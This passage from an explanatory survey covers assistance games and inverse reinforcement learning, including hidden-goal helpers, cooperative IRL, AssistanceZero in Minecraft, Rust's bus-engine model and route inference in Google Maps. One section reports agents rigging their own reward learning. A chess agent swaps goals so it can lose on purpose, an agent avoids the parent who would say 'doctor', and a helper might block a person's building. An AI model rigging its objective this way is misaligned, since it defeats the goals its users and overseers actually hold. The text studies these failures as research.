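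Helping now is worth 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 6, or about 2.18. If the helper waits, there is a 77% chance of a second left turn, after which helping is worth 2.58. After a right turn, it should leave the bags alone. Waiting is therefore worth 1.99, slightly less than helping now. If the penalty for fetching the bags back is 10 instead of 6, helping now is worth 1.45 and waiting is worth 1.85, so the helper should wait.

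With many goals and long episodes, a helper can't examine every possible future like this. Fern and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first works out how good each action would be if the goal were known, then averages over the belief:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(s,a).$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the helper's action $a$ if the goal is $g$ and the helper acts perfectly from then on. This shortcut assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step. The second shortcut, called a rollout, assumes that the helper acts once and the person then finishes the task alone. The table shows the results of both shortcuts for the bags, after one left turn.

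| Cost of a wrong guess | Help now | Wait: correct value | Wait: first shortcut | Wait: rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 2.45 | 0 |

The first shortcut overestimates the value of waiting, so the helper waits when it should act if the cost is 6. The rollout assigns no value to waiting, which makes the helper act too soon at a cost of 10.

### A hard problem and an easier one

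Finding the best policy for a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning in POMDPs. It remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has a deterministic result, because the person's choices can still supply randomness. In POMDPs, the same restriction lowers the difficulty to NP-complete.

Fern and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a helping problem. A small example is whether every $x$ has a $y$ that makes the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$" both true. The person tosses a coin to set $x$ to true or false, and then the helper sets $y$. The person's secret goal is one of the two clauses, and the helper earns a point if that clause is true. Here the helper can guarantee the point by making $y$ the opposite of $x$. When a puzzle has many variables and clauses, deciding whether such a guarantee exists is PSPACE-complete.

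The person in this proof is unusual because their actions reveal nothing about the goal until the episode ends. Fern and colleagues therefore define an easier model, the helper-action MDP, in which the person is competent and recognises good help. For each action the person might take, the helper can offer a matching one, such as opening a door that the person would have to open anyway. If the offered action suits the goal, the person accepts it and the helper earns one point. Otherwise the person does something else, and the helper loses no points.

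Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a short-sighted rule now does well. The helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability.

Each rejected offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the helper offers to open the left door and the person goes right. The goals still on the list are those that suit going right but not left. They cannot outweigh the goals that suit going left, or the helper would have offered the right door. Since the two groups do not overlap, the surviving group holds at most half of the total. After $n$ rejections, at most $2^{-n}$ of the original probability remains, and the true goal $g$ is still part of it. So

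$$n\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person rejects at most nine offers, however long the episode lasts. A helper that knew the goal from the start would have no offers rejected, so nine is also the largest possible regret. Fern and colleagues give an example in which every helper has an average regret of at least half of $\log_2|G|$, or about five for 1,000 goals. A more far-sighted rule therefore could not improve the worst case much. If each goal has only one suitable action in each state, the short-sighted rule is optimal on average.

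This guarantee depends on the person never taking an unsuitable action, because a single mistake would permanently remove the true goal from the list. For their working systems, Fern and colleagues instead start from softmax choice, which gives every action some probability under every goal. The helper then adjusts these probabilities to the person's habits.

### Three trials of the helper

Fern and colleagues tested the helper with 12 computer science graduate students in two games. In the first, the player fetched wood, food or gold on a grid of 49 cells and had to open a door to enter each new cell. The helper could open one door before each move. In the second, the player cooked one of eight dishes, and the helper could do everything except pour ingredients or put them back on the shelf. The cooking game falls outside the helper-action model because the player cannot simply ignore a wrong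 step by the helper, as they can a wrongly opened door.

They compared the number of actions the players took with the calculated minimum for someone working alone. This probably understates the savings, since real players are not perfect. In the door game, the helper saved 55% of actions with rollouts and 51% with the first shortcut. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the helper saved 64% with rollouts and 54% with the first shortcut. The helper with rollouts acted more readily there, while the one with the shortcut waited until one dish was much more likely than the rest, as the bags example would suggest.

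Searching further ahead had limited benefit. With simulated players, it raised the savings in the door game from 54% to 62%, but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference.

The third trial used 810 logged requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The helper suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after each click. It needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request, compared with 1.37 for an existing program that made only one prediction and considered fewer folders. The Windows default needed 2.6, so the existing program had already achieved most of the reduction. The trial also simulated the user, who accepted every suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise took the best route, whereas real users may overlook a good suggestion.

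### When the person can teach

In a hidden-goal MDP, the person acts as if nobody were drawing conclusions from their behaviour. But a person who knows that a helper is watching may choose an action because of what it reveals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the person as a second decision-maker. In their game, both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees the reward parameters $\theta$, which describe what the person wants. Both try to maximise the same total:

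$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^{H}_t,a^{R}_t;\theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ is the helper's. The helper does not take over the person's desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should make coffee for them, not want coffee itself.

A person who shares a reward with the helper has a reason to teach it, as a two-step example shows. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The helper watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. At first, the helper considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

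Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person likes staples slightly better. A person who considers only their own step makes two staples, worth 1.02. The helper concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the first step is worth only 1.00, but the helper then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

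Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task well. An observer who assumed this would conclude from one paperclip and one staple that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that experienced users of a system that learns from demonstrations will depart from expert behaviour in order to teach the system.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid world, using 500 random sets of reward parameters. The expert demonstrator maximised reward during the demonstration. In one example, it went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the helper learned little about the rest of the map, while the teaching demonstrator also visited a second rewarding area. Helpers that learned from the teaching demonstrations estimated the rewards better and lost less reward when they later acted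 alone. The teaching demonstrations came from a program that took into account how the helper would interpret them, so the experiment does not show how well people would teach.

### One planner for two players

Games in which several players hold private information are usually much harder to solve than POMDPs, because each player has to reason about what the others may have seen. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the only private information is $\theta$, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP with a single imaginary coordinator.

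The coordinator sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, it gives the helper an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The person takes the action listed for the true $\theta$, and the coordinator updates its belief from that action. The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state, the helper's belief about $\theta$ and, for the person, $\theta$ itself.

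With three actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, however, the coordinator already has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules to choose from. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the person has full information to change how a planner computes values. This reduces the complexity by an exponential factor without losing optimality, and the method no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person still taught, and the helper obtained more reward by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

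The reduction finds the best result two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies in advance. A person using a machine for the first time has no such agreement with it. If the person makes one of each item as a signal but the helper takes the choice literally, or the person means it literally but the helper reads it as a signal, the result can be worse than the computed optimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem open.

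### Building houses in Minecraft

Early studies of such games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a blueprint of a house, which only the person can see. The person and the helper can both place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, where each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. An action earns a point if it brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and loses a point if it takes the building one step further away.

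Laidlaw and colleagues train the helper by fixing a model of the person's behaviour and searching for the best response to it. This makes the person part of the environment again, as in the hidden-goal MDP. The helper can learn to understand only the kinds of teaching that the modelled person does.

No program can store a separate probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses, so AssistanceZero, the learning algorithm, uses a neural network to estimate how likely each kind of block is in each cell, which takes only 11,000 numbers. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the helper and estimates the total future reward. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations, calculating rewards by averaging over the predicted houses. Training adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices.

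Separating prediction from action in this way seems to matter. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Early in training, a helper that doesn't know the house mostly puts blocks in the wrong places, and the PPO helper learned to build almost nothing. Even after they added incentives to build, it contributed only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. The modelled person working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person placed or broke 158 blocks, and the two together completed 80%.

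The result also depends on the model of the person. Two programs trained only to earn reward predicted real players badly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when people finished 25%. Programs that imitated 18 recorded games by five people predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and search came close to people in both its actions and its building speed, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final helper.

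They then tested the helper with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in a balanced order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a helper trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human player. None of the houses had appeared in training. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating helper 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed other wrong ones too.

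Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. A model trained over whole conversations would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. They did not test this proposal. The Minecraft study also did not include a helper trained on human preference ratings, which is how language models are usually trained.

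### Goals that the helper can influence

In all of these models, the goal exists before the helper does anything. The participants in the Minecraft study had a blueprint, but someone building a house for pleasure may not have thought about the roof yet. If the helper builds a flat roof and the person likes it, the helper may conclude that the person already wanted one, even though the helper's own action helped create that wish. If flat roofs are easier to build, a helper that scores itself by how well it satisfies the person's final wishes has a reason to encourage the person to want one.

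Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment $\mu$ that the agent happens to be in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

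$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can then change how much it finds out, but not what there is to find out.

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because in Bayesian learning the expected belief after an observation equals the belief before it. In the left-turn example, the probability of the first goal has a 0.55 chance of rising to 0.82 and a 0.45 chance of falling to 0.11, which averages to the original 0.5.

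Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent first and adopts the career that parent recommends. Banking earns 10 points if it is the right career, and medicine earns 1.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
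| The same career, each equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, the child can't favour either career in advance, but the parents may still disagree. If they do, the right career depends on whom the child asks, so there was no existing answer for the child to discover.

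An unriggable process can still lead a program to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program should try to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose the swap.

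A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. In the last row of the table, suppose asking the mother also loses the child one point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 points for banking, while asking the father yields only 1 point for medicine. Yet asking the father would have been one point better by the standards of either career.

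Armstrong and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained agents on a small map with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money. Because it hadn't asked, it still got half credit for the money, for an expected score of 4.9. Its score would have been −0.1 if judged by the parents' answer, "doctor".

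### Whether there is a goal to find

One reply is that the models in this section do not have this problem. In a hidden-goal MDP and in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the goal is drawn at random at the start, so learning about it is uninfluenceable. The helper's reward depends on the true $\theta$, not on what the helper believes or what the person later approves of. A helper that plans with such a model has no incentive to try to change the goal, because no action in the model can change it.

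The reward design can undo this protection. In one attempt to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the helper only for the blocks it placed. They warn that such a helper might try to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself, even though the blueprint never changes.

The more basic objection is that people may not have a fixed $\theta$. Someone probably wants coffee before the helper arrives, but their view of how they want to live in thirty years may form only as they think about it, talk to others and try things out, and that process could lead to different views. A helper that assumes a fixed goal has no incentive to steer the process, but it can still do so by accident. It will then treat the result as evidence of what the person wanted all along, as with the flat roof. Because its model is misspecified, more observations of the same kind might not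 correct the mistake.

One could say that the person's values already exist in some sense, because their brain determines how they would respond to each new argument or experience. The helper could then learn a list of possible outcomes, one for each series of arguments and experiences the person might encounter, but someone would still have to decide which outcome counts as the person's goal.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a helper could aim for the goal the person would have formed if nobody had switched the helper on. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, since nothing the helper does now can alter what would have happened without it. In the map experiment, they applied the idea by fixing in advance that the mother's answer counts. The agent went straight to the right place when it already knew what she would say. When it did not know, it asked her, unless the parents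 were certain to agree, in which case it asked the father, who was closer.

For the builder, the corresponding goal is the house they would have designed alone. The helper would have to predict that house without seeing it, and the builder might prefer one the two of them designed together. The approach also requires designers to decide in advance what counts as asking and whose answers matter. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can change the learning process while the system is running, that process will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection means giving up the ability to correct the process later.

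## A hidden reward function: bus engines, robots and route choice

A helper with a list of possible goals only needs to work out which one the person has. Often there is no list, and the hidden reward function depends on a set of unknown numbers, such as how heavily a manager weighs a repair bill today against the risk of a breakdown later. An observer who knows the environment can try to estimate these numbers from the manager's decisions.

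### When to replace a bus engine

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of Zurcher's records to estimate how he weighed the costs. The records contained monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs for 162 buses. Rust based his estimates on the 104 most recently bought buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions.

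The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The two actions are to keep the engine and to replace it, and replacement sets the mileage back to zero. In the version Rust preferred, the reward function has two unknown numbers:

$$R(x,\text{keep})=-c\,x,\qquad R(x,\text{replace})=-C.$$

Here $x$ is the number of 5,000-mile steps, $c$ is the rise in monthly running costs per step, and $C$ is the cost of a replacement. Running costs include fuel, repairs and the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down, although the accounts do not record that loss. Rust sets the running cost of a new engine to zero because a cost that is the same every month whatever Zurcher does cannot affect his choices.

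If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the records leave out. For example, a part may have failed, a driver may have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or the service bays may have been full. Adding random errors to the policy instead would mean assuming both that Zurcher follows the best policy and that he departs from it.

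### From unseen shocks to softmax choice

These circumstances add a payoff shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to the reward of each action. Zurcher sees the shocks and takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, while the observer knows only their distribution. Rust assumes that the shocks are new every month and affect later mileage only through Zurcher's choice, so the Q-values do not depend on this month's shocks.

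Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the extreme value distribution with mean zero and scale $\sigma$:

$$\Pr(\varepsilon\le z)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-z/\sigma-\kappa}\right),\qquad \kappa\approx0.577.$$

The best option is worth at most $z$ only if every option is worth at most $z$. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$\Pr\!\left(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le z\right)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-(z-V(s))/\sigma-\kappa}\right),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

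The value of the best option therefore has the same distribution as a single shock, moved up by $V(s)$, and its mean is $V(s)$.

The choice probabilities follow from this. If $Q(s,a)$ rises by a tiny amount, the value of the best option rises by the same amount when $a$ is the best option, and otherwise stays the same. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore the rate at which $V(s)$ rises with $Q(s,a)$:

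$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial Q(s,a)}=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

This is softmax choice with $\alpha=1/\sigma$. Writing out the Q-values gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\!\left\{\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')}{\sigma}\right\}.$$

The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes optimal values without shocks, takes the maximum over actions instead of this logarithm of a sum. The two values converge as $\sigma$ approaches zero, but otherwise the soft value is higher. With two options worth 1 and 0 and $\sigma=1$, the soft value is 1.31 rather than 1, because the person can switch to the second option on days when the shocks favour it.

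### Two ways to compute the costs

Rust's method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, first estimates the transition probabilities from the odometer readings, which requires no theory of Zurcher's decisions. In a given month, a bus from the newest three groups stayed in the same 5,000-mile interval 30% of the time, moved up one interval 69% of the time and moved up two 1% of the time.

The algorithm then searches for the values of $C$ and $c$ that maximize the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions. For each pair it tries, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation. The loop starts from any guess at the 90 values $V(s)$, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess until the values stop changing. The softmax formula then gives the probability of each decision Zurcher made, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. An outer loop adjusts $C$ and $c$ to raise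 it.

The inner loop takes the most computation. Each repetition is only guaranteed to shrink the error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, and Rust set $\gamma$ to 0.9999 per month, so halving the error can take almost 7,000 repetitions. He used Newton's method instead, which solved the equation in about a minute on an IBM PC. But the number of operations in each Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so a problem with ten times as many states takes about a thousand times as long.

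In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed the conditional-choice-probability method, which requires less computation. Rawat and Rust explain that it avoids the inner loop because the observer uses Zurcher's observed behaviour to predict what he will do later, instead of computing a new policy for each trial value.

For the buses, the observer would first count how often Zurcher replaced the engine at each mileage. These frequencies and the odometer data determine what can be expected after each action if he continues to behave in the same way. The Q-value then has three parts:

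$$Q(x,a)=-C\,N(x,a)-c\,M(x,a)+E(x,a).$$

$N$ is the expected discounted number of replacements, starting with the present decision. $M$ is the expected discounted sum of the mileage steps in the months when he keeps the engine. $E$ is the expected discounted sum of the later shocks to the options he chooses.

The observer never sees these shocks but can compute the mean shock to a chosen option, which is $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An option that Zurcher takes only 5% of the time has an unusually favourable shock when he takes it, about $3.0\sigma$ on average, compared with $0.05\sigma$ for an option he takes 95% of the time.

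Since $N$, $M$ and $E$ do not depend on $C$ or $c$, the observer computes them once. The observer then searches for the two costs that make the observed choices most likely, without solving a Bellman equation.

This method is less precise because errors in the frequencies carry over into $N$, $M$ and $E$. Rust had very few observations above 300,000 miles, and at some mileages the frequency was 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus. One remedy is to compute new choice probabilities from the estimated costs and repeat the procedure. If the estimates converge, they match the nested algorithm's estimates from the same choices.

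### What the estimates say about Zurcher

As with the two cafés, choices alone do not determine the scale, so Rust set $\sigma$ to 1 and measured costs in units of the shocks. He also knew what a replacement cost in dollars, so these units can be converted to dollars. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Newest three groups | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated replacement cost $C$ | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
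| Actual replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Value of one unit | $810 | $746 |
| Estimated monthly cost increase $c$ per 5,000 miles | 0.0048 (0.0018) | 0.0023 (0.0006) |
| The same in dollars | $3.91 | $1.71 |

(The dollar figures follow from the other rows. Rust's text gives $3.75 and $1.70.)

Engines in the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. The model's estimates suggest he did so because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast. This is only indirect evidence, since Rust inferred the faster rise from the replacements and had no separate data on maintenance costs to check it against.

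Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. A model in which only the current month counts ($\gamma=0$) fits worse, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. It would also require the running costs of the newer buses to rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles, which is implausible. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the data processing and obtained essentially the same p-values. But it is hard to tell from the data how far ahead Zurcher looked, because discount factors of 0.98 and 0.999999 fit almost equally well.

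The shape of the cost function was also uncertain. Rust tried several shapes that implied very different behaviour at high mileages, but his statistical tests could not rule out any of them. He therefore showed Zurcher the curve that each shape implied for the monthly chance of replacement. Zurcher picked the curves that level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, which come from running costs that rise in proportion to mileage or to its square root.

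The assumption that shocks do not carry over from month to month held up less well. If it is true, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once the mileage is known. Rust found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses, but he did find some for the newer ones, which he suspected came from lasting differences between individual buses.

The main reason to estimate costs rather than just describe behaviour is to predict what would happen if circumstances changed. Engine prices had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly how Zurcher would react to a different price. With estimates of $C$ and $c$, Rust could change the price, re-solve the model and compute the new replacement rate. The short-sighted and far-sighted models agree at the actual price, but the short-sighted one predicts a much stronger response to price changes.

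Rust did not check these predictions against a real price change. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments that come closer to such a test. In these experiments, a model estimated from the control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour.

### A reward for a robot

Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a different purpose. Engineers often cannot write down a good reward function for a task they want a robot to do, such as scrambling an egg. If a program could infer the reward function from a demonstration, the robot could learn the task by trial and error in a simulator.

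Ng and Russell start from the assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Suppose rewards depend only on the state and the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ always takes action $a^*$ in state $s$. It is optimal if, for every state and every other action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'}\left[T(s'\mid s,a^*)-T(s'\mid s,a)\right]V^{\pi}(s')\ge0.$$

When the policy is known, $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards with known weights, so each condition is a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under such conditions, can therefore be used to search for the rewards.

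Optimality alone doesn't determine the reward function. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards that maximise the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the second-best action, summed over all states. They also cap the size of each reward, since doubling all rewards would double the gaps, and subtract a penalty $\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$ that favours rewards of zero.

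For example, suppose a person in a hallway always turns right into room B and stays there, and never turns left into room A. Optimality requires only that $R(B)\ge R(A)$. If rewards may lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the linear programme maximises

$$10\,[R(B)-R(A)]-\lambda\left(|R(A)|+|R(B)|+|R(\text{hallway})|\right).$$

When $\lambda$ is below 10, the inferred reward is 1 for room B, −1 for room A and 0 for the hallway. When $\lambda$ is above 10, every reward is zero. The −1 for room A comes from the rule for choosing among rewards, since the person's behaviour gives no reason to think that A is unpleasant.

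### A probability for every reward

Suppose the person turns right on only eight days out of ten. If every choice was optimal, the rooms must be exactly equally good, which is a strange conclusion to draw from a clear tendency. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using softmax choice and giving every possible reward function a probability. For observed states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the posterior is

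$$P(R\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_t\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s_t,a')}},$$

where $Q^*_R$ is the optimal Q-value under reward function $R$.

Three hypotheses start out equally likely: the Q-value of turning right is one point higher than that of turning left, equal to it, or one point lower. With $\alpha=1$, the eight right turns and two left turns give them posterior probabilities of 86%, 14% and 0.2%.

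Most problems have infinitely many possible reward functions, so the algorithm samples from the posterior. It makes a small random change to the current reward function, solves the MDP again and compares the new posterior probability with the old one. It always accepts a change that raises the probability and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. In the long run, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

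The Bayesian method's extra assumption is the prior. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's solution is the most probable reward function under a particular prior, in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The Bayesian method can also measure the uncertainty in its results. If two very different reward functions explain the behaviour equally well and are equally probable at the start, they remain equally probable.

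### Assuming as little as possible about the path

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each path $\tau$ by a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average features equal the demonstrator's averages $\mu$. Many distributions meet this condition, so the method chooses the most evenly spread of these, which is the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$.

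To find it, one adds the constraint to the entropy with a multiplier $\theta_k$ for each feature and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero. If the environment involves no chance, the result is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}}.$$

The multipliers act as the weights of a reward function, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. Starting from initial weights, the algorithm solves a soft Bellman equation backwards from the destination, then follows the resulting policy forwards to compute its average features. If the demonstrators drive 12 miles of motorway on average and the policy's average is 9, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles and repeats both steps. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm can't get stuck in a local optimum, unlike expectation-maximisation for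 latent MDPs.

The maximum entropy model differs from Bayesian IRL when some roads offer more alternatives than others. Suppose a left turn leads to one café, and a right turn leads to a second junction with a café on each side, and all three trips have the same total reward. The maximum entropy model gives each trip a probability of one third, so two thirds of people turn right. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the two turns at the first junction have equal Q-values, so half the people turn right and a quarter go to each café there.

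The first answer makes sense if a person who turns right can still pick whichever café suits them better that day. It makes less sense if the two "cafés" are two doors to the same café, because the shocks to the two doors would be almost identical, but the softmax formula treats them as independent.

The difference was small on real routes. Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy method on taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, and lecture slides from the University of Toronto reproduce the results. On average, the fastest route overlapped with 72.4% of the actual route. A maximum-margin method, related to Ng and Russell's, reached 75.3%, a model in the style of Bayesian IRL 77.3%, and maximum entropy 78.8%. Some 53% of the maximum-entropy predictions matched more than 90% of the actual route, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

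When the environment involves chance, the 2008 formula counts random events as part of the entropy, which makes the demonstrator appear to seek risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

### One formula with different meanings

The causal-entropy model gives the same choice probabilities as Rust's model of Zurcher, as Rawat and Rust show. The reason lies in the average shock to a chosen option, $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Averaged over all the options in a state, it is

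$$-\sigma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is $\sigma$ times the entropy of the choice. An agent that receives this much extra reward for behaving unpredictably therefore has the same soft Bellman equation as a person who responds to unseen shocks.

Zurcher's choices look random only to an outsider, whereas the agent in the causal-entropy model prefers to mix its actions. Rawat and Rust doubt people care about entropy for its own sake, but they mention a third interpretation for one-off choices, in which entropy represents the cost of finding out about the options. Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness in their softmax as error. Their model is also slightly different, because they compute Q-values as if the demonstrator will make no errors later.

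The interpretation matters when someone wants to use the inferred reward to help the person. Suppose two options have Q-values of 1 and 0, with $\sigma=1$. Under either interpretation, the person takes the first option 73% of the time. If the remaining choices are errors, the person gets 0.73 on average, and a helper that always imposed the first option would raise this to 1. If they are responses to real shocks, the person gets 1.31 on average, and the same helper would lower this to 1.

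### Routes from 110 million trips

Solving the soft Bellman equation is manageable for 90 mileage steps but much harder for a road network. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used a graph of about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn, and the destination ends the trip. They trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length.

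They learned rewards instead of a policy because a policy would need a separate set of turns for every destination. A reward for each edge of the graph works for all destinations. The program can compute these rewards in advance, and a fast search then finds the best route when a user asks for one.

To save computing time, Barnes and colleagues combined the earlier methods. In their model, the driver compares all paths for the next $H$ turns, as in maximum entropy, and considers only the best path after that. With $H=0$, this is a maximum-margin method. With $H=1$, it is Bayesian IRL keeping only the most probable reward function, and with no limit on $H$ it is maximum entropy. The model performed best with $H=10$, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy at that setting. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may plan in a similar way, considering nearby options carefully and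 approximating the rest.

The reported relative improvement in route quality over a hand-tuned system was 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. Quality here means how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For cars worldwide, this rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about 7 percentage points. Worldwide data were not available for two-wheelers, but in nine test cities their rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, or about 11 points.

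Barnes and colleagues did not measure whether people arrived sooner or liked the routes better. Exact matching is a strict test, because a route with one different turn counts as a failure and two people may take different routes between the same places. But everyone in the data was using navigation, so some of the matches may have occurred because people followed the app's directions.

The richness of the reward function mattered more than the rule for choosing one. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for cars in the nine test cities. The hand-tuned system reached 42.7%.

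| Reward function | Maximum margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | Combined, best $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted road features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| A separate number for every edge | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
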